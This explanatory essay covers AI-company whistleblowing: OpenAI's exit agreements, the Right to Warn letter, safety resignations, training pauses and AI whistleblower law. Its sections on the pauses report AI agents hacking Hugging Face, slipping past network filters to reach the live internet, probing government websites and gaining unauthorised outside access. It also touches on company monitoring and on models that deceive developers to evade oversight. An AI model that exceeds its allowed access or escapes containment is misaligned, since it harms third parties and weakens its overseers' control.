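# AI company employees and whistleblowers as a source of pressure for safety

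## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Current and former staff sometimes try to change how these companies behave, in four ways. Internal objection means raising a concern with a manager, the board or a company hotline. In a collective letter, several employees make a demand together, usually in public. In a public resignation, an employee leaves and cites the company's conduct as a reason, but need not disclose anything confidential. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator or a legislator. One person may do several of these, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he resigned publicly from OpenAI, where he was a researcher in the governance division, and then helped to organise a letter.

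Staff learn of dangers before outsiders do because companies test and use their models internally before releasing them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Staff also have scarce skills, so losing many of them at once would seriously harm a company. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees were ready to quit unless he returned, according to *OpenAI loses its voice*, from the technology newsletter Platformer. He was soon reinstated. Because those employees were siding with Altman against the board, the episode is evidence of their leverage but not of a wish for caution.

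### How the exit papers worked

Several prominent people left OpenAI in May 2024, including the safety researcher Jan Leike, and few former employees would talk about the company. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, found one reason in OpenAI's exit paperwork. She described the paperwork in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) and in a second Vox article five days later, which drew on many more documents.

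OpenAI's exit agreements used departing employees' equity as leverage. Employees of private technology companies often receive most of their expected pay as a share in the company, which vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule set in their contract. They tend to think of vested equity like salary already in the bank. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, so an employee's equity could be worth millions of dollars. The company's separation letter required departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

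A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. The agreement OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a confidentiality clause and a lifelong nondisparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company even with true statements that reveal no secrets. The agreement itself was secret, so former employees breached it if they merely acknowledged that it existed, and they could also lose their equity for a breach. They got nothing new in return, because the contract's "consideration", meaning what a party receives for signing, was equity they had already earned.

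In two cases that Piper reviewed, employees had seven days to sign before the papers expired, and OpenAI resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. After one former employee declined to sign and got legal advice, the company changed its approach and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash, so he would still own his units but might never be able to sell them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

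Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Under the exit papers, he would lose it unless he signed within 60 days. If he signed, he could never again criticise OpenAI or explain that a contract was the reason for his silence. He refused to sign, and wrote publicly that he had quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability).

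It is less clear whether Kokotajlo would have lost the money. Christian reported in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company* that Kokotajlo said he had to give it up. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned release. When Vox asked if this was a change of policy, the company answered only that the statement "reflects reality". Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage. Kokotajlo still had to decide based on the terms he was given, and such a threat can work even if no one carries it out. Piper found that most former employees gave in. The threat probably weighed most on long-serving staff, who had earned the most equity and seen the most inside the company.

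### Altman's apology and the signatures

Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before.

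Piper's second article made this harder to accept. Kwon himself had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition, and so had Diane Yoon, the head of personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles employees' equity. Those documents allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and to decide who took part in tender offers.

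Altman's signature rules out the idea that the arrangement was the work of junior lawyers, but it does not prove that he had read the clauses or remembered them. OpenAI gave no direct answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge. Nothing in Piper's documents contradicts the claim that OpenAI never took back any equity. But that claim is compatible with all the former employees' complaints, since people who sign under threat keep their equity.

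Within a week of the first article, OpenAI removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It did not promise that everyone could sell their equity regardless of what they had signed or said, but a spokesperson told Piper that former staff had historically been eligible to sell and that the company expected no change. On 31 July, Kwon told a group of US senators that OpenAI had voided the clauses for all current and former employees, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024). This was slightly too broad, since OpenAI still reported an exception for mutual agreements in its answers to a company survey, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

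The agreements restricted more than criticism. In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that staff had needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

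### The letter of 4 June 2024

The release in May left confidentiality agreements in force, so former staff could now criticise OpenAI but not necessarily disclose what they had seen there. On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the whole industry. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. All four signatories then employed at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

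The signatories called on companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process by which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators, and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
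3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an organisation, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
4. It will not retaliate when present or past staff make confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed".

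The signatories justified these demands by arguing that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how good their safeguards are and how large the various risks may be. The companies also have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and the signatories did not believe that special corporate governance structures could change that. Governments could require companies to share only a little of the information, and civil society could require none, so current and former employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, and ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

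Later events support the letter's premise about information. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The premise about weak legal duties is more dated, since California passed a transparency law for frontier developers in 2025.

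I find the step to the conclusion weaker than the premises. If companies' incentives make them unreliable about sharing information, those incentives are also a reason to doubt their promises not to punish the people who share it.

The signatories did not address this. One answer is that some promises are easy to check. A former employee knows whether a contract forbids criticism and whether the company has cancelled any equity, and OpenAI's exit papers brought the company bad publicity. Retaliatory dismissal is harder to police because an employer can nearly always give another reason for it.

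Other readers thought the letter offered little evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed, and suggested that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. Kokotajlo made one specific complaint in the press that day, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later reversed its denial, as Senator Warren's office noted that August.

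OpenAI responded that staff already had the channels they needed. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", as The Star reported in *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers* (2024), and to question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", while Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply to the Washington Post, whose report ran in Stars and Stripes. The hotline predated the letter by two or three months, but it led to the company's own staff, and the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts.

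### Public disclosure and trade secrets

The demand about public disclosure met the most serious objections. Executives fear that agreeing to it would make their companies unmanageable, or let staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, a worry that Transformer considers reasonable. Another objection is security. OpenAI (2026), in a statement about its own policy, cites its technology's implications for US national security as a reason to keep trade secrets confidential. Nobody can take back a document once it is public, and details showing that a safeguard is weak might also help someone defeat it.

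The signatories accepted that people reporting a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process for reporting to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, once an adequate one exists. They insisted on the freedom to go straight to the public only where no such process existed, so a company could make public disclosure rare by building one that works.

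This answers the charge of a general licence to leak, but it leaves open who decides that a process is "adequate" or has "failed". In practice an employee would decide, and that employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. EU law offers one way to narrow that discretion. OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells European staff that the law may protect public disclosure if the authorities or the company failed to act in time on an earlier report, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Under such conditions, a court judges whether the employee's belief was reasonable. The security objection still has some force, but it applies more to publishing technical detail than to saying that a safeguard has failed.

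### What the companies have adopted

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its policy for raising concerns. It replaced the three-page text with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. The new version has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society. Staff can report these concerns anonymously through the hotline. The compliance team reviews each report with experts and may pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, though OpenAI does not treat this process as a formal investigation. Staff may also go to any government body, including Congress, without telling the company first. The policy forbids retaliation and lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct.

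The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version of the policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revision met eight of them at least in part and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It also found no way for employees to appeal the outcome and no clear sign that the ban on retaliation binds OpenAI beyond what statutes already require. US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

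Anthropic has gone further on nondisparagement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company promises not to impose nondisparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If an agreement does include a nondisparagement clause, the signer may still raise those concerns and disclose that the clause exists. Staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on the reports, and a complaint about the officer in charge can go to a board member. Anthropic's separate, published reporting policy covers only such breaches. Other misconduct falls under policies that were not public when AIWI reviewed the published one.

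In January 2026 AIWI counted xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had not yet published a whistleblowing policy. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind referred the institute to Google's general code of conduct and to internal documents, while xAI reported that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. The Right to Warn signatories had criticized whistleblower statutes for the same limit. Karl Koch, who co-leads AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded to the group's campaign for companies to publish their policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

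Companies' descriptions of their own policies need to be read with care. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute that they fully protect disclosure to external parties when internal channels fail, and the question gave accredited journalists as an example. OpenAI's note to its answer mentions only government agencies. No policy published by OpenAI or Anthropic contains the promise in the letter's last principle, that employees may make confidential information public once other routes have failed.

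In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026). The three said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo (2026) in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni said he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Turner and colleagues, who help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, add that OpenAI repeated its charge without offering further evidence. OpenAI's policy gives employees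 the right to report to government bodies but not to private evaluators, so a researcher who talks to an evaluator depends on the company's view of what the job allows.

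## Public resignations and staff letters, and what followed

A resignation or a letter can attract great attention and still change nothing at the company. Four questions help to judge whether it worked:

1. Did the person or group make a definite demand, which an outsider could later check?
2. Did the company change its conduct?
3. Could something else, such as an accident or a news report, have caused the change?
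4. Did the change last?

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements does well on most of the four questions, though Piper's reporting deserves much of the credit. Few later cases do as well. The questions measure only the effect on the company, but some of the people involved acted to inform the public, or because they could no longer do the work in good conscience, rather than to win a concession.

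### Jan Leike, May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was the most important part of the offer, because researchers need computing power for almost every experiment on large models. OpenAI announced no schedule, so it could give the team little in the first year without clearly breaking its promise.

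Both men left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) later quoted that line. Also in May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%.

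Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Within days the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Before the end of May the board created a safety and security committee, which still exists.

Leike's complaint about computing power was the easiest to check, and OpenAI did not give way on it. It disbanded the team it had promised the computing power to. The committee lasted, but it is unclear how much Leike's resignation contributed to its creation, because Sutskever's departure and the scandal over the exit papers came in the same two weeks.

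### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, February 2026

Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). He listed AI as just one of several linked crises, along with bioweapons, and planned to turn to poetry.

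Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same week. Headlines grouped the two resignations together, but she was objecting to a business decision, while he had objected to the direction of the world. In a New York Times essay, she pointed out that she resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*.

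Hitzig objected to something specific, but the tests had already started when she spoke. Sharma's letter included little that Anthropic could simply agree to do. In February, the same month as the letter, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Anthropic's argument concerned what happens when one developer pauses and others continue. Five months later, more than a thousand employees across the industry raised the same problem with the US government.

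### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several frontier AI companies argued that their employers might be close to automating AI research. Capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them, and competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories' one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

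The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) later put the number at more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leike, by then at Anthropic, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

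"Pacing the Frontier" can be read as joint lobbying by an industry and its workforce. The letter is hard to see as pressure on a chief executive who signed it. Its request went to a government, and the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it. It also rested on the premise that nobody can be expected to slow down alone, which is the companies' own reason for not slowing down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Researchers who had worried privately could now see how many colleagues agreed, and anyone objecting to a hasty training run could point to the chief scientist's signature. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, though the letter itself did not demand this.

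The letter's vocabulary spread quickly. OpenAI described a pause in August as "pacing model development", which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, took as an echo of the letter. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they must. A company that adopts the word can still decide for itself how much time is enough. The article called "pacing" the "more anodyne term" and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

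I think the letter put only weak pressure on the companies. Its demand on the government was specific enough to check, but there have been few results so far. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Sharing information could be a step towards what the signatories wanted, though Condon does not connect it to their letter.

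### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026 (Nolan says Monday). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

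According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This was a prediction based on the company's incentives, so he was not a whistleblower in the sense used here, despite the Axios headline.

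Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement about something without precedent, and many serious researchers put the figure far lower. His statement that Anthropic lacks a plan is more useful to an outsider because it describes work he runs.

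By Lichtenberg's count, Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Coxon was more junior than Leike and his message was much the same, so neither seniority nor novelty explains the gap. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view only in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left, and by September 64% of Americans in one poll thought building them rapidly was bad. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

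The attention reached politicians within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but published a plan for Anthropic to keep building. If that account is right, Amodei largely accepted Coxon's view of the danger but not his view of what to do about it. Coxon's complaint was about a race, which Anthropic could leave but could not end by itself.

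### David Robinson, October 2026

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced that he had resigned and wrote that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

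The OpenAI safety leader who quit wanted frontier AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He did not think new rules alone would be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

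That reply does not answer Robinson's objection, because strengthening safeguards after each failure is the method he was criticising. But OpenAI had moved some way towards his position before he published his essay. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It cited aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow, but called their level of rigour an aspiration. Robinson's essay came too late to have caused this, though he may have argued for it while he still worked there. A change of culture is also much harder for outsiders to check than a new document.

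### What caused OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in training are the biggest change that anyone has linked to staff pressure in 2026. Nolan described researchers' growing concerns and the July letter, then wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused "partly in response". The order of events suggests that accidents mattered more than staff pressure.

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped its models from running in research environments where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the hack and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had already committed to pausing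 development at that level in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that dates mostly from 2023. The company did not mention the staff letter in its post, and Coxon resigned three weeks later.

OpenAI's silence about its staff is weak evidence that they had no influence, because a company has little reason to advertise that its employees can force its decisions. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and three other senior figures had recently left. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, described "a lot of real concern internally" in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Freedman and Shipper were both outsiders, and it is unclear how much they knew about the leaders' reasoning.

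Anthropic is a rough comparison. Its leaders and staff had signed the same letter, and it paused some evaluations after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that with its safeguards in place it did not need to pause its most capable models. The letter alone therefore does not explain why OpenAI went further. OpenAI had suffered the more serious breach, had the Astra finding and had lost senior safety staff, and the comparison does not show how much each of these contributed.

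The September pause is a better test because it came after Coxon's post. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had been training a model significantly more powerful than Astra since 28 August. It kept training for the next 12 days while his post spread. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, and afterwards paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. In a report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet."

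Coxon may still have influenced how far the pause went. OpenAI widened it in the days after the incident, while lawmakers and experts were pressing companies to slow down, and announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. His resignation had added to that scrutiny. But according to Forlini, August was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and both times it paused, one of its models had just escaped. The departures of Leike, Sharma and Hitzig had not led to a pause.

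The pauses were short, but the safeguards have lasted longer. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the stricter security OpenAI introduced after July had proved insufficient by September. The second pause ended on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described training its frontier models without live internet access. It now also monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August, OpenAI had estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. These measures improved containment at OpenAI but did not give employees the way to slow the whole frontier that they had asked for.

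### The charge of hype

Sceptics suspect that warnings of extinction are a form of advertising, because investors may pay more for a share in a product powerful enough to end the world. Frightened politicians may also pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals cannot. Axios reported this charge in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* and replied that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations. It also conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". The timing adds to the suspicion, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

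Coxon replied that he had given up his stake. Anthropic's equity begins to vest after six months and he left after four, so he had nothing "to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, which a sceptic could fairly mention, but someone who accuses a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to be trying to promote its shares. Kokotajlo had also put his OpenAI equity at risk. Some other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably earned their equity by then.

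Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but Coxon could be sincere and still misjudge where the technology is heading. The suspicion of self-interest fits the executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier" better, because they kept their shares and asked for government action that would also bind their competitors. But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation for their concern. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, well before either company was preparing to sell shares, machine learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of it.

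## What whistleblower law protects

Jacob Coxon needed little help from whistleblower law, because he had already left Anthropic and was making a prediction, not disclosing a secret. An employee who wants to report a hidden danger and keep their job needs a statute that forbids retaliation. Such a statute defines which workers it covers, what they may report and who may receive the report. It also defines what each side must prove if the employer dismisses the worker, and what a court can order if the worker wins. A report has to meet all the statute's conditions, so an accurate warning can go unprotected because the employee sent it to the wrong office.

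### Lawful dangers under general US law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is close to what AI staff need, but only government employees can use it, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Laws for the private sector mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

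Much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed, before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, that a model could escape from its test environment, and had told a government body. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. The Right to Warn signatories complained about the same gap two years earlier.

One reason to tie protection to violations is that a judge can compare conduct with a written rule more easily than assess a technical prediction about what a model might do. But courts have applied the "substantial and specific" standard to federal employees for decades without requiring them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

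### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, closed part of the gap. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower chapter protects reports that a developer has broken the law's transparency rules. It also protects reports of a danger that breaks no law, if the danger is "specific and substantial" and results from a "catastrophic risk".

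That term has a narrow definition. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
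- evade the control of its developer or user

An employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. But a warning that a model might kill 20 people would fall below the threshold unless the model might also cause enough injuries or damage.

The most disputed definition is "covered employee", which means "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The definition clearly covers someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a researcher who trains models or an engineer who happens to read an alarming log.

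Critics object that late amendments narrowed this group, since earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. People outside safety teams may be the first to see a problem, and anyone with mixed duties has to guess how a court would classify their job before deciding whether to speak up.

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that it protects the people best placed to recognise a catastrophic risk, and that other staff keep their rights under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 covers reports of legal violations, and SB 53 created some new ones. For example, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Section 1102.5 therefore protects any of its employees who report such a failure. The defence is weak, though, for dangers that the company never promised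 to prevent.

Covered employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report critical safety incidents there. An employee who warns that office about a danger that breaks no law may have less protection than one who writes to the Attorney General.

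Large developers must also run an internal channel where employees can anonymously report what they believe in good faith to be a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter, except that officers and directors don't receive reports in which they are accused.

An employee who wins in court can recover reasonable legal fees. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the "chilling effect" on colleagues when deciding. The Attorney General must produce an anonymised annual report on these disclosures from January 2027, so there is no official count yet of people who have used the law.

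### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), in May 2025 with support from both parties. It has a companion in the House (H.R. 3460). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, as well as to a supervisor or a colleague with power to act.

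The bill would protect reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The third category is the most important for dangers that break no law, and it has no minimum number of deaths.

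An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A successful employee would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

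The bill borrows its burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

If a company fires an evaluator a month after the evaluator's report and cites missed deadlines, a manager's message complaining about the report could satisfy the first step, even if the deadlines also mattered. The company would then need strong evidence, such as written warnings that predate the report. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

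The bill also bars any contract, including an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration, from waiving these rights. This would stop a company from using exit papers like OpenAI's to block a report to Congress. A nondisparagement agreement could still stop former employees from criticising the company in public, because the bill protects only reports made inside the company or to officials.

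### The gaps in the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports the bill but wants it changed. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis it published in July with the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, objects most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. No other federal whistleblower law contains the phrase, so courts might need years to settle its meaning.

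The phrase has some justification, because every frontier model carries some danger and a company might reasonably object to a complaint about a hazard it was already dealing with. But "substantial and specific" already excludes vague or trivial worries, and an employee often can't know what the company has done about a hazard.

Some people who could spot dangers would get no protection. Frontier AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before release, and these testers don't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also protect employees on work visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country along with their job.

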